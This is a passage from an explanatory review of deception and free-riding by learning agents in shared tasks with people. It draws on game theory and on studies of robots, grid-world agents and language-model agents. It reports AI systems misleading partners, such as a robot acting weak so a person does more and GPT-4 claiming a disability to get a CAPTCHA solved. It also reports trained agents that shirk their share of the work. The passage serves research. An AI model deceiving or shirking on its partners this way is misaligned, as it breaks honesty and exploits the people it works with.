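# Deception and free-riding by learning agents in cooperative tasks with people

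## What deception and free-riding mean in a shared task

Suppose a person and a robot push a table across a room. Both do better the closer the table ends up to its target, but pushing tires the person, and the robot's designer has set a penalty for using motor force. Each would therefore benefit if the other did most of the pushing. The robot free-rides if it pushes less and lets the person make up the difference. It deceives the person if it acts so that they come to believe something false, for instance that its motor is weak, and work harder as a result. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and game theory study both behaviors, partly because a machine can learn either one without anyone having asked for it.

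Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, model the table problem as a pair of scores. Each party loses points for the error that remains at the end, and further points for the square of its own force, multiplied by a constant that sets how much effort matters to it. The error penalty is the same for both parties, but they conflict because each is penalized only for its own effort.

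### Agents, rewards and equilibria

Here, an agent is a program or robot that chooses actions to increase a numerical reward. Its partner is the person or other agent who shares the task. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its actions from what it observes, such as how much force to apply given a table's position and speed. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy as the agent tries actions, so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Training with people is slow and expensive, so designers often rely on self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself or with agents trained alongside it. Cross-play tests an agent with partners it did not meet in training.

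Such training often settles near a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be unfair, and it can leave every player worse off than another set of strategies that none of them can reach alone.

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, give the general form of the problem. For two players, player i's utility is

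u_i = R(a_1, a_2) − c_i(a_i)

where a_1 and a_2 are the two players' actions, R is the shared reward, which both receive, and c_i is the private cost, which player i alone pays for its own action. Economists know games of this kind as public goods games. The task is cooperative because both players gain when R rises and neither gains from failure as such. Their interests still differ, because the partner's effort raises R for free while one's own effort raises it at a price.

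In one of their examples, two robots push an object towards a target one unit away. The object moves a distance equal to the sum of their pushes. The shared reward is minus half the squared distance remaining, and each robot also loses half the square of its own push from its score. Each robot's best push is therefore half the distance the other leaves uncovered. Only pushes of one third each satisfy this for both robots, so the object stops a third of a unit short. Both would score higher if each pushed 0.4, but the best reply to a partner who pushes 0.4 is 0.3, so each robot has an incentive to push less.

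The same logic applies to larger teams. In *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments for agents with mixed motives, team members divide the output, and each contributes until its private marginal cost equals its share of the marginal output. Each member therefore ignores what its extra effort would be worth to the others.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) applies similar accounting to language-model agents arranged in a ring. Each agent either gives up some reward to look up a hazard and warn the next agent, or skips the query and collects a private reward for the local alternative. The correctness of an agent's final answer depends on the previous agent's query, not its own, so an agent benefits from its own query only through a team bonus that requires every agent to have made the query. If one agent skips, the others gain nothing by querying, so it is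 an equilibrium for no agent to query.

### Free-riding as a gap in effort

Free-riding means gaining from the shared reward while bearing much less of the effort than the partner. Qu and colleagues measure it as the difference between the two players' costs at equilibrium. By that measure, the two robots that stop a third of the way short are not free-riding, because they both do too little by the same amount.

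The lopsided case can arise in a smaller game where two players each choose whether to work. Both receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working lowers a player's own payoff by 0.4. If one works and the other rests, neither gains by switching, because the worker's payoff would fall from 0.6 to 0 and the idler's from 1 to 0.6. One player does all the work in this equilibrium, even though the rules treat both identically. Which player ends up idle depends on the strategies they had when learning began.

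Machine-learning researchers also call a trained agent that contributes little a "lazy agent". It may contribute little because effort reduces its reward, as in the games above, or because the training procedure never credited its contribution. The agent has an incentive to shirk only in the first case.

### Deception by intent and deception by function

The dictionary definition of "deceive", to cause someone to believe something false, is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* points out that it would include a white object under coloured light and a speaker who passes on an honest mistake. The traditional definition adds intent, so a deceiver must deliberately cause a belief that he or she knows or believes to be false. Some philosophers accept that deception can be inadvertent, but many others reject this and use "mislead" for causing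 false beliefs, whether intentionally or not.

Other parts of the traditional account suit robots well. A person can deceive without making a statement, for example by packing a bag as though for a holiday or by keeping silent. On this account, an act counts as deception only if it leaves someone with a false belief.

Deception by AI systems is hard to define in terms of intent because, as Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) observe in *AI Deception*, it is controversial whether these systems have beliefs, desires or even goals in the strict sense. They define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and argue that the risk depends on the pattern of behaviour, regardless of what produces it. In a later survey, also titled *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) say deception occurs when a signal leads the receiver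 to a belief, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the sender. Their formal version compares the receiver's belief with the sender's, so it attributes a belief to the machine, though not an intention.

The most careful argument for defining deception without intent comes from the philosophy of biology. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. Almost everyone calls this deception, though almost nobody thinks the firefly plans it. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that a definition requiring intent excludes the firefly, while one that merely drops the requirement cannot distinguish deception from error. They instead define deception by function, meaning the effect that explains why a trait exists. A heart's function is to pump blood, for example, because pumping explains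 why animals have hearts and the thumping noise does not. On their account, a state is deceptive if its function is to misinform and it does misinform. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) extends this account to people, who can then deceive without meaning to.

The functional view of deception fits trained agents unusually well because training is a selection process that researchers can inspect and rerun. Suppose a robot hesitates before it pushes, and its partners conclude that it is weak. If the hesitation survived training because partners who drew that conclusion worked harder, then its function is to mislead them, whereas if it comes from a slow motor, the same false belief is an accident. A single episode is therefore not enough to identify deception, because that requires knowing why the behaviour persisted.

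Deception here means behaviour that induces a false belief in the partner and is selected because that belief benefits the deceiver. It need not involve conscious intent. Artiga and Paternotte would object to requiring a benefit, since some white lies leave the teller worse off. But they acknowledge that they found no real case of this in nature outside humans, and reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the reward, so the disagreement matters little for trained agents. The partner need not lose from the deception, because a designer can include the partner's own activity in the robot's reward. This is a realistic option in rehabilitation, where patients tend to reduce their effort when a robot helps too much (slacking).

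### Doing one without the other

An agent can free-ride without deceiving anyone. In *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) simulated groups of five players who could each contribute 1 unit to a pool. The pool tripled and everyone took an equal share, so a contributor got back only 0.6 of its own unit. Defectors and deceivers both free-rode by keeping their unit. Defectors did so openly, and punishers fined them. Deceivers avoided these fines by passing for contributors, and only separate interrogators could catch them.

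Deception without free-riding is just as easy to find, most obviously where there is no joint work to shirk. Park and colleagues describe how AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, learned to send forces towards one place to distract its opponent from an attack elsewhere.

Misleading a partner in order to do less combines deception and free-riding, and this combination matters most in a shared task. In the earlier example of an object one unit from its target, suppose a person replaces one robot and wrongly believes that the other robot cannot push at all. The person then pushes 0.5, and the robot's best reply is 0.25. The losses below are utilities with the sign reversed.

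| Situation | Robot's push | Person's push | Total | Robot's loss | Person's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Best equal effort | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Person believes the robot cannot push | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.156 |

The false belief cuts the robot's loss by almost half and raises the person's loss by about 40 per cent. It also brings the object closer to the target than the honest equilibrium does, so someone measuring only the shared reward would see an improvement. These figures come from arithmetic on an example that Qu and colleagues built for another purpose, and they assume a hypothetical person who always responds optimally to their own beliefs.

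In a second example from Losey and Sadigh, the shared result gets worse. A person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Each can fetch up to two plates a round, though not while the other is carrying. Both gain a point for every plate on the table at the end, and each pays for its own carrying: 0.2 times the square of the number fetched in a round for the robot, 0.25 times for the person. If the person knows the robot's cost, the equilibrium has the robot fetch all four plates, for a score of 2.4 against the person's 4. (The free-rider there is the person.)

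Suppose the person does not know the cost and takes the robot's actions as sincere evidence of it, an assumption called the trusting human model. The robot does better by fetching one plate and stopping. The person concludes that the robot's cost of carrying is high and fetches two plates, so three plates reach the table instead of four. The person ends with 2 points and the robot with 2.8. If the person began by thinking any cost between 0 and 1.5 equally likely, they conclude from the single plate that the cost is between one third and 1, which rules out the true value of 0.2.

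### Where the behaviour comes from

Evidence about such behaviour means different things depending on how the behaviour came about, and there are four main origins.

Some agents learn to deceive or free-ride by trial and error. In a simplified cooking game that Qu and colleagues built, a standard learning algorithm produced a free-riding pair in all 30 training runs, and bargaining agents have learned to feign interest in items of little value to them. Selection over generations can also produce deception. Wagner and Arkin, in *Acting Deceptively*, describe earlier experiments by Floreano and colleagues in which robots evolved to signal that they were near food when they were not. This happened when the robots were genetically dissimilar and selection acted on individuals, whereas colonies of similar robots evolved cooperative signals. Such results show that an incentive is enough to produce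 the behaviour. However, they usually come from agents paired with other agents, and behaviour that exploits a training partner may fail against a person.

A robot can also compute a misleading action from a model of the person, though how well the action works depends on how accurate the model is. The plate-carrying robot's designers did not tell it to mislead, but they gave it a model in which people take actions at face value, and the best plan with such a person is misleading. Wagner and Arkin's robot, which hides from a pursuer, was designed to deceive. Its algorithm uses a model of the pursuer to choose a false signal, such as tracks that lead down the wrong corridor.

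Language models add a third origin, because a prompt can set them a task they were not specifically trained for. Park and colleagues cite GPT-4, which got a person to solve an "I'm not a robot" test for it by claiming to have a vision disability. The behaviour then depends on the instructions as well as the training, and rewording the prompt may remove it.

Finally, an experimenter can write the strategy by hand. Sarkadi and colleagues did this with their deceivers, so their simulation determined only how common each strategy became. Handwritten strategies help show how people react, since every participant meets the same behaviour, but they cannot show that a learning agent would have found that behaviour. Losey and Sadigh used both computed and handwritten strategies. Their simulated robots computed misleading actions from the trusting model, but the robot that their ten human volunteers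 met followed a fixed rule inspired by that model. The volunteers' reactions are therefore evidence about the rule and only indirectly about the planner.

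## Choosing a game in which misleading or shirking can appear

A learning agent can only pick up a bad strategy that its task rewards. If two robots receive the same reward, face no penalty for moving and can see everything, neither gains by misleading the other or leaving it to do the work. To study either behaviour, a researcher has to build the incentive into the game. The incentive depends on which rewards and costs are shared, what each partner knows, and whether the partners can talk, meet again, recognize each other and leave.

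### What the rules permit

Free-riding needs a shared reward and a private cost, and the standard public goods task of experimental economics has both. Each of n players starts with e tokens and puts some of them, c_k, into a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by M and divides it equally, so player k ends with

u_k = e − c_k + (M/n)(c_1 + … + c_n)

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* that the players face a dilemma only if M, the multiplier on contributions, lies between 1 and n, the number of players. In the usual version, with four players, 20 tokens each and M = 1.6, a contributed token is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the giver. If all four give everything, each ends with 32 tokens. If one player keeps everything while the others give everything, that player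 ends with 44 and the others with 24. With M above 4, even a selfish player would gain by giving.

The size of a player's private loss also matters, even when it doesn't change the equilibrium. *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions* describes a game with three versions that differ only in how much one player loses by departing from the equilibrium. If people make mistakes more often when they lose less by them, that player's behaviour should differ between versions even though the Nash equilibrium is the same.

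Deception requires one player to know something the other does not. The plate-carrying robot of the previous section could mislead the person only because its cost of carrying was private. Robots often have this advantage, since people tend to start with a wrong idea of what a robot can do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* presents a model that a robot can use to decide whether to reveal its capabilities. The person's costs may not stay private for long. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot estimated a person's cost function while the two moved together, and for a representative participant the estimate settled in about 20 seconds. Even if both players' costs are known, a player can shirk without deceiving anyone when nobody can see how hard that player pushes.

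Talking makes it easier to mislead a partner. The plate-carrying robot could pretend that fetching plates was hard for it only by leaving them unfetched, whereas a robot that could simply say it was weak would lose nothing by the claim itself. But talking also lets a partner complain, ask for an explanation or extract a promise, all of which may discourage shirking. Adding a chat channel to an experiment therefore makes misleading easier and may also reduce shirking.

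If the partners meet only once, a player has no reputation to protect. Suppose they play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, each player does better to defect whatever the other does. Now suppose that another round follows each round with probability δ, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. Cooperating gives an expected total of 3/(1 − δ) and defecting at once gives 4 + δ/(1 − δ), so neither player gains by defecting if δ is at least one third. If both know which round is the last, cooperation fails, because each does better to defect in that round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

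Further rounds also make it more useful to deceive a partner through actions, because a false belief benefits the deceiver only if the partner still has a move to make. They also let a person try to teach the partner. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* reports that people put more time and effort into this game with a learning agent than with agents that followed a fixed strategy, possibly because they were trying to guide it towards the stag. An experimenter who uses only scripted partners will miss this extra effort.

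Recognizable players risk their reputation when they shirk openly. They also gain more from shirking in disguise, as the deceivers in Sarkadi and colleagues' simulation did. Anonymity removes the risk and most of the need for disguise. In physically coupled tasks, people may also struggle to tell whether their partner is a human or a machine, according to *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*. Participants may then blame a person for a program's idleness.

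The option to leave and work alone limits exploitation, though sometimes not by much. The person who wrongly believed that the robot could not push lost 0.156, but they would have lost 0.25 by pushing alone, so they would have had no reason to leave even after discovering the truth. With an honest partner at equilibrium they would have lost only 0.111, so the option to change partners would have protected them.

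An exit can also undermine worthwhile cooperation. In *Computational joint action*, De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues (2024) simulated a Stag Hunt in which the solitary option cost a player 5 whatever the partner did, a joint stag hunt cost each player 1, and hunting the stag alone cost 10. The simulated pairs settled on the stag only when each player had reliable information about the other's last move and assumed that the other was predictable. In experiments with people, exits also distort the averages, because the participants who feel most exploited are likely to leave first, which makes the partner look better than it was.

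### Four families of game

Researchers have mostly worked with four kinds of game, and a bad strategy looks different in each.

In bargaining games, two players divide a set of items, and each knows only what the items are worth to itself. In Deal or No Deal, for example, the players exchange messages and offers before agreeing on a split, and each player's payoff is the value it places on the items it receives. There is no work to shirk, but a player can mislead the other by pretending to want an item and later giving it up in return for something better.

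A basic public-goods game lets players free-ride but gives them little room to deceive. Each player chooses how many tokens to contribute, and a free-rider contributes few. The payoff formula sets the incentive to free-ride, so the experimenter knows exactly how strong it is. However, players cannot be clumsy, arrive late or look busy. The cooking game Overcooked creates the same incentive, with more realistic actions, if its designer penalizes the cooks for moving.

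Grid-world social dilemmas place players on a map, and each player usually sees only part of it. Players move one square at a time, and the rules assign points to events such as picking up an apple, or a coin in the game of Coins. A selfish strategy is a pattern over hundreds of steps rather than any single step, so the researcher has to choose a measure that detects it.

In physically coupled movement, two people, or a person and a robot, act on the same object or on handles linked by motors. Their actions are continuous forces, and the payoff is often the effort itself, which players feel rather than see as a score. A player can shirk just by pushing a little less hard. Psychologists have long known that people pull less hard in a group tug-of-war than alone, an effect called social loafing, but Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) noted in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*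 that nobody had examined it with game theory.

### Gathering and Wolfpack: temptation without a payoff table

The designer of a matrix game sets the temptation to defect in the payoff table. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) showed how that temptation can instead arise from what agents learn. In this early study, agents played only with other agents, not with people.

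A two-player dilemma has four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. R must exceed both P and S, and 2R must exceed T + S, so that players do better by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T exceeds R), fear (P exceeds S) or both. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, while Stag Hunt has only fear.

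In the grid game Gathering, two agents earn a point for each apple they collect, and a collected apple grows back after a set delay. Each agent can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other agent from the map for a while but earn neither agent any points. The rules do not mention cooperation or defection, and the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

Leibo and colleagues trained the agents by trial and error for 40 million steps in many versions of the game. Agents fired often where apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and seldom where apples were plentiful. To find out whether this was a dilemma, the researchers took policies from the peaceful settings as "cooperators" and those from the aggressive settings as "defectors". They played these against each other in every combination and averaged the scores to estimate R, P, S and T. A game is a sequential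 social dilemma if the payoffs measured this way satisfy the inequalities above.

Most of the dilemmas found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove the rival. Fear arose because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture brings a larger reward if both are near when one of them touches it. Some settings of this game also produced a prisoner's dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. This is probably because aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A payoff table does not show these differences in difficulty. An agent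 may therefore behave well only because it has not yet mastered the bad alternative.

However, neither game is a good test of shirking, because agents lose no reward by moving and the defector in Gathering is busier than the cooperator. The payoffs also depend on which policies the researchers sorted into each group. To study free-riding on a map, a designer needs to add a chore that benefits everyone but takes time away from earning reward.

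### Clean Up, with and without anonymity

In Clean Up, players can shirk a shared chore. Five players share a map with an orchard at one end and a river at the other. They earn points only by collecting apples, which grow more slowly as pollution builds up in the river and stop growing once it passes a threshold. Cleaning the river helps everyone, but nobody can clean and pick apples at the same time, so a free-rider stays in the orchard and leaves the cleaning to others.

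Hughes and colleagues tested 120 people in groups of five and paid them for the points they earned. Each group played seven episodes of about two minutes in each of two conditions, and the order was reversed for half the groups. In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players had the same colour, and each person saw only their own bar.

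People cleaned significantly more when they were identifiable, and their groups collected significantly more apples. They took turns cleaning the river rather than dividing it into territories, and groups that relied more on turn-taking tended to earn more. A fair group might therefore have one player cleaning and four eating at any given moment, and an observer who saw only a short stretch of play would mistake the four eating for free-riders.

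The researchers separately trained 120 artificial agents for each condition and sorted them into groups of five. These agents showed the same contrast between conditions and also took turns. But Hughes and colleagues had given them a concern for reputation by adding this term to their reward:

r_i = −α max(c̄ − c_self, 0) − β max(c_self − c̄, 0)

Here c_self is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. Since α was about 15 times β, an agent lost far more by cleaning less than average than by cleaning more. In the anonymous condition, heavy noise obscured how much the others had cleaned. The result shows that such a motive is enough to reproduce the human pattern, though Hughes and colleagues caution that people may have had different motives. It gives no reason to expect ordinary reward-seeking agents to behave well once others can identify them, and most learning algorithms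 do not cooperate in Clean Up at all.

The human comparison also cannot separate the effect of recognizing people from the effect of seeing their record, because colours and contribution bars changed together. Players could give up 4 points to fine another player 40, and free-riders are easier to fine when players can recognize them. People and agents never played together, so the study does not show whether people would hold a machine to the same standard. The two versions of the game also differed. For people, apples grew at full speed until 30 per cent of the river was polluted and stopped growing at 60 per cent, whereas for agents growth slowed from the first pollution and stopped at 32 per cent.

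### Games played through forces

Braun and colleagues turned the prisoner's dilemma into a reaching task. Two people sat side by side, each holding the handle of a robot, and moved a cursor forward to touch a 15 cm wide bar anywhere along its width. One end stood for cooperation and the other for defection, though the players did not know this. As they moved, each robot resisted like a spring, and the stiffness of both springs depended on the sideways positions of both players.

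The experimenters took the stiffness values from the prison sentences in the original story: 3 years each for mutual cooperation, 7 each for mutual defection, and 0 and 10 if only one defects. Let x be 0 at the cooperative end and 1 at the other. Linear interpolation between the four outcomes then makes player 1's stiffness proportional to

3 − 3x_1 + 7x_2

Moving all the way to the defecting end therefore lowers a player's resistance by 3 units and raises the partner's by 7, wherever the partner is.

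Eight pairs played 20 sets of 40 trials, and the ends of the bar could swap meanings between sets. Within a set, pairs began at chance level and moved towards mutual defection, while mutual cooperation fell below chance. Eight other people played alone with a handle in each hand and mostly found the cooperative solution. The forces were the same, but each of these players felt the forces on both handles.

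When this game is played on paper, people cooperate almost half the time. Braun and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Their players knew how many trials there would be, could make very small concessions that gained little from each other, and were unaware that their choices affected the partner's load. This last point limits what the experiment can show about shirking, since the players harmed each other without knowing it. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* (Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun, 2021) supports this reading. It found that the average position moved only from 0.5 to about 0.7 over a set. The learning rule that best matched the players used only the force on their own hand and a penalty for departing from habit, so two partners can make the work harder for each other without either thinking about the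 other.

In *Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies*, Chackochan and Sanguineti (2019) varied how much players knew about their partners. A virtual spring linked the hands of two people who could not see, hear or talk to each other. Both moved from the same start to the same target, 10 cm away, but each had to pass through a different intermediate point and saw only their own. Players scored lower the farther they passed from their own point and the farther apart the two hands were on average. To score well, both players had to find a path through both points.

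Fifteen pairs took part, five in each of three groups. One group could only feel the spring, another also saw an arrow showing its force, and a third saw the partner's cursor. All the pairs settled into a stable pattern, but those who saw the cursor learned faster and passed closer to each other's points. They also moved almost in step, close to the computed Nash equilibrium. Pairs who could only feel the spring tended to alternate, with each player leading towards their own point and letting the spring pull them towards the other's. The difference between groups was statistically significant only at the second point.

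Players in this task swap between leading and following within a single movement. A follower looks rather like a free-rider, because the partner's force is moving their hand, but the researchers' simulation produces the same alternation from players who treat their partner as noise. Afterwards the participants gave no consistent account of what their partner had been trying to do. People may still track a partner's actions without being able to report them, since Sullivan, Buggeln and colleagues (2026) find signs of such tracking even in involuntary responses, in *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions*.

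De Vicariis and colleagues repeated the task with 18 pairs and placed the intermediate points so that two routes were equally good and the players had to settle on the same one. Only 16 of the 36 players learned to pass close to their partner's point, and the extra information from the force arrow made no significant difference. Some pairs kept switching between routes. In others, both players ignored each other, even though this took more effort. Such a pair has a coordination problem, which a researcher could easily mistake for selfishness. Chackochan and Sanguineti acknowledge a related weakness in the original task. Its cooperative and non-cooperative solutions are indistinguishable, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether one player is exploiting the other.

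### A person opposite a learning machine

The studies above paired agents with agents or people with people, but Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had people play against a machine that adapted to them. Each person moved a mouse or a finger to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the person's action and on the machine's action, which the person could not see. The machine had its own objective, which was neither the same as the person's nor opposed to it.

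Twenty people took part in each of three experiments with the same pair of cost functions, and only the machine's learning rule changed. When the machine quickly adjusted its action to lower its own cost, play moved from the Nash equilibrium to an outcome that favoured the person. In another experiment, the machine's action was a multiple of the person's. The machine tried two slightly different multiples, compared its own costs and shifted towards the multiple with the lower cost. By the end, its cost was not significantly different from the lowest possible. This left the person worse off, even though people responded optimally to the bar they saw.

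An agent's learning rule can therefore determine who gains from a game whose payoffs look neutral. This was not deception as defined here, because the bar always showed the person's true cost. It was not free-riding either, because the person and the machine had no shared reward and the machine made no effort.

### Matching the game to the question

Each design leaves something out, and a study of a new agent will usually need more than one.

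| Research question | Suitable design | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Does a private cost of effort lead players to contribute less? | Public-goods task with an adjustable multiplier | Players cannot be clumsy or pretend to work |
| Do agents discover harmful strategies that nobody wrote into the rules? | Gathering or Wolfpack, with payoffs measured from learned policies | Movement is free, so defection is not shirking |
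| Does being recognizable reduce free-riding in a group? | Clean Up, identifiable and anonymous | Recognition and contribution records change together |
| Will an agent misrepresent what it wants? | Dividing items with hidden values, with talk | There is no joint work to avoid |
| Will a robot act weak so that a person works harder? | Task of two or more rounds with a private cost, such as carrying plates | A computed strategy may rest on a wrong model of the person |
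| Do partners who feel only their own load make the work harder for each other? | Prisoner's dilemma played through forces | Players do not know that they affect each other |
| How does information about a partner change coordination? | Reaching task with two intermediate points | Selfish and cooperative solutions look the same |
| Can a learning machine steer a person to its own advantage? | Continuous game with hidden machine actions | No shared reward and no physical effort |

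## Why learning agents leave the work to a partner, and how training can prevent it

The work-or-rest game from the opening section is small enough to solve by hand, and it has most of the problems found in larger tasks. Each player receives a reward of 1 if anyone works, and working subtracts 0.4 from a player's payoff. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | Partner works | Partner rests |
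|---|---|---|
| Player works | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 1 |
| Player rests | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0 |

In the two free-riding equilibria described earlier, one player works and gets 0.6 while the other rests and gets 1. In another equilibrium, both players work 60 per cent of the time, and each expects 0.6. Resting gives a player q on average if the partner works with probability q, and working gives 0.6. The two are equal when q = 0.6, so neither player can gain by changing. Both work in 36 per cent of rounds, which wastes effort, and nobody works in 16 per cent.

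The worker earns 0.6 in all three equilibria, so it does no worse with an idle partner than in the even-handed outcome. The pair's total is higher with an idler, at 1.6 against 1.2. Whether or not such a split is unfair, it makes each player dependent on a particular partner.

Suppose many pairs learn the game separately, with chance deciding which member of each pair ends up idle, and the first player from one pair is then matched with the second player from another. In a quarter of cases both rest and earn nothing. In another quarter both work and earn 1.2 between them. In the remaining half one works while the other rests, and together they earn 1.6. The average total falls from 1.6 to 1.1, although no player has changed its behaviour.

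### How a small lead becomes a fixed role

Learning rarely stops at the even-handed equilibrium, because that equilibrium is unstable. Let p be the first player's probability of working and q the second's. The first player's expected payoff is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) − 0.4p

and its slope with respect to p is 0.6 − q. A player who learns by following this slope will work less whenever the partner works more than 60 per cent of the time, and more whenever the partner works less than that. The partner follows the same rule, so each player's change pushes the other in the opposite direction.

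If each step is a tenth of the slope, the gap between p and q grows by 10 per cent at every step. If the first player starts at 0.50 and the second at 0.52, the second always works after about 40 steps, and about five steps later the first never does. Swapping their starting values swaps their roles. In a real training run, random initial settings and lucky early successes create this small initial difference.

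### Effort that costs something and effort that earns no credit

The idle player in this game rests because working reduces its reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) showed that agents that all learn from a single team reward can also become idle when effort carries no penalty. The paper's example is a two-player football team that learns from the number of goals it scores. Once one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots make the result worse on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. The only downside of its shooting is that the team loses the chance of a better shot, but without practice the weaker player never improves.

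Sunehag and colleagues found that when one central program learned to control two agents in simple maze games, one agent became active and the other lazy, because the second agent's experiments got in the first one's way. Agents that learned separately had a different problem because each saw only a small part of the map. An agent could be rewarded for something its teammate had done out of sight and wrongly credit its own last action.

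Both difficulties are failures of credit assignment, the task of working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared result. Sunehag and colleagues proposed to learn the team's expected future reward as a sum of individual parts:

Q ≈ Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2)

Here h_i is what agent i has observed so far and a_i is its action. Training adjusts both parts at once to reduce the error in the total. After training, each agent chooses the action with the highest value in its own part. In the maze games, agents trained this way clearly outperformed both the central program and the separate learners. Sharing one network between the agents also helped, since agents that react identically to the same observations cannot easily divide into a worker and an idler.

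Measuring an agent's contribution more accurately does not stop it from being lazy if the laziness comes from a penalty for effort. In the work-or-rest game, a player whose partner already works adds nothing to the shared reward by working. Even if its contribution were measured exactly, it would get 0 credit for working and lose 0.4 for the effort, so it would do better by resting. In a simulation, a researcher can test for the two causes by setting the effort penalty to zero and training the agent again. If the agent is still lazy, the penalty cannot be the whole explanation.

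### Idle cooks in Overcooked

Qu and colleagues looked for free-riding caused by individual penalties in a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks move around a five-by-five grid, pick up onions at two places and carry them one at a time to a pot. Both cooks receive 1 point when either picks up an onion and 10 when either delivers one. Each cook loses 0.2 points for moving and 2 for a collision. Both can see where everyone is, who is carrying an onion and which onions are available, so hidden information cannot explain idleness.

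The researchers trained 30 pairs with independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO), a standard method in which each agent adjusts its own policy in limited steps to raise its own reward. Each agent interacted with the game about two million times. In all 30 runs, one cook learned to avoid moving and collected the shared reward for its partner's work.

Even small penalties can produce this result because the idle cook shares the reward for its partner's work. A cook loses 2 points for every ten moves, while both cooks gain 11 points each when either one picks up and delivers an onion. The idle cook's incentive to move therefore depends only on how many more onions the pair would deliver with its help, and helping also exposes it to collisions.

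Free-riding doesn't show up in self-play scores because each idle cook is paired with the partner that learned to work around it. Qu and colleagues therefore ran cross-play tests, in which they paired every agent with agents from other runs and allowed no further learning. They averaged each pair's score over ten episodes of 128 steps and arranged the results in a grid, with pairs that had trained together on the diagonal. The grid for the standard agents was a checkerboard of high and low scores. Pairs of free-riders scored low, just as two resting players get nothing in the small game.

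The experiment is strong evidence that a private penalty can make free-riding the normal outcome of training, at least in this kitchen with this algorithm. It does not show what a person would do with an idle partner, because all of the partners were other trained agents. A person might take over the work, as the training partner did, or stop and wait.

### Language models that fall silent

Language-model agents can also leave the work to a partner even when they aren't penalized for producing output. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, a training framework in which two agents take turns on a mathematics problem. One agent plans and monitors progress, and the other carries out the reasoning. Both use the same model with different instructions, and they are rewarded only for the final result. After training, the reasoning agent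 often returned blank text or just copied or summarized the planner's words, so the planner did almost all the work.

To measure each agent's contribution, Zhang and colleagues prevented the model from attending to one turn and recorded how much its predictions for the next turn changed. A small change meant that the turn had contributed little. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent's shrank as training went on. This measure detects blank and redundant turns well, but it doesn't distinguish helpful turns from harmful ones, because a misleading step can also change what follows.

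On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the pair's score fell slightly, from 75.0 before training to 74.4 after it. An instruction not to give trivial replies raised the trained pair's score to 75.6. A difference of 0.6 points is only about three problems, so the clearer finding is that training did not improve accuracy and one agent stopped contributing.

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution to the learning update by the number of turns in the exchange. Suppose two exchanges reach the same correct answer, one in two turns and one in four. Each turn has a weight of one half in the short exchange and one quarter in the long one. Unless the longer exchange provides a learning signal at least twice as large, training reinforces the short one more strongly. Early in training, exchanges with blank or copied replies were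 also shorter, so the formula gave their turns more weight.

The researchers argue that the same bias operates when both exchanges fail, but this is harder to accept, because by the same arithmetic each turn of the shorter failure should be discouraged more. The explanation therefore works best for successful exchanges. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it, which suggests that the formula was only part of the cause.

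### Paying to protect another agent

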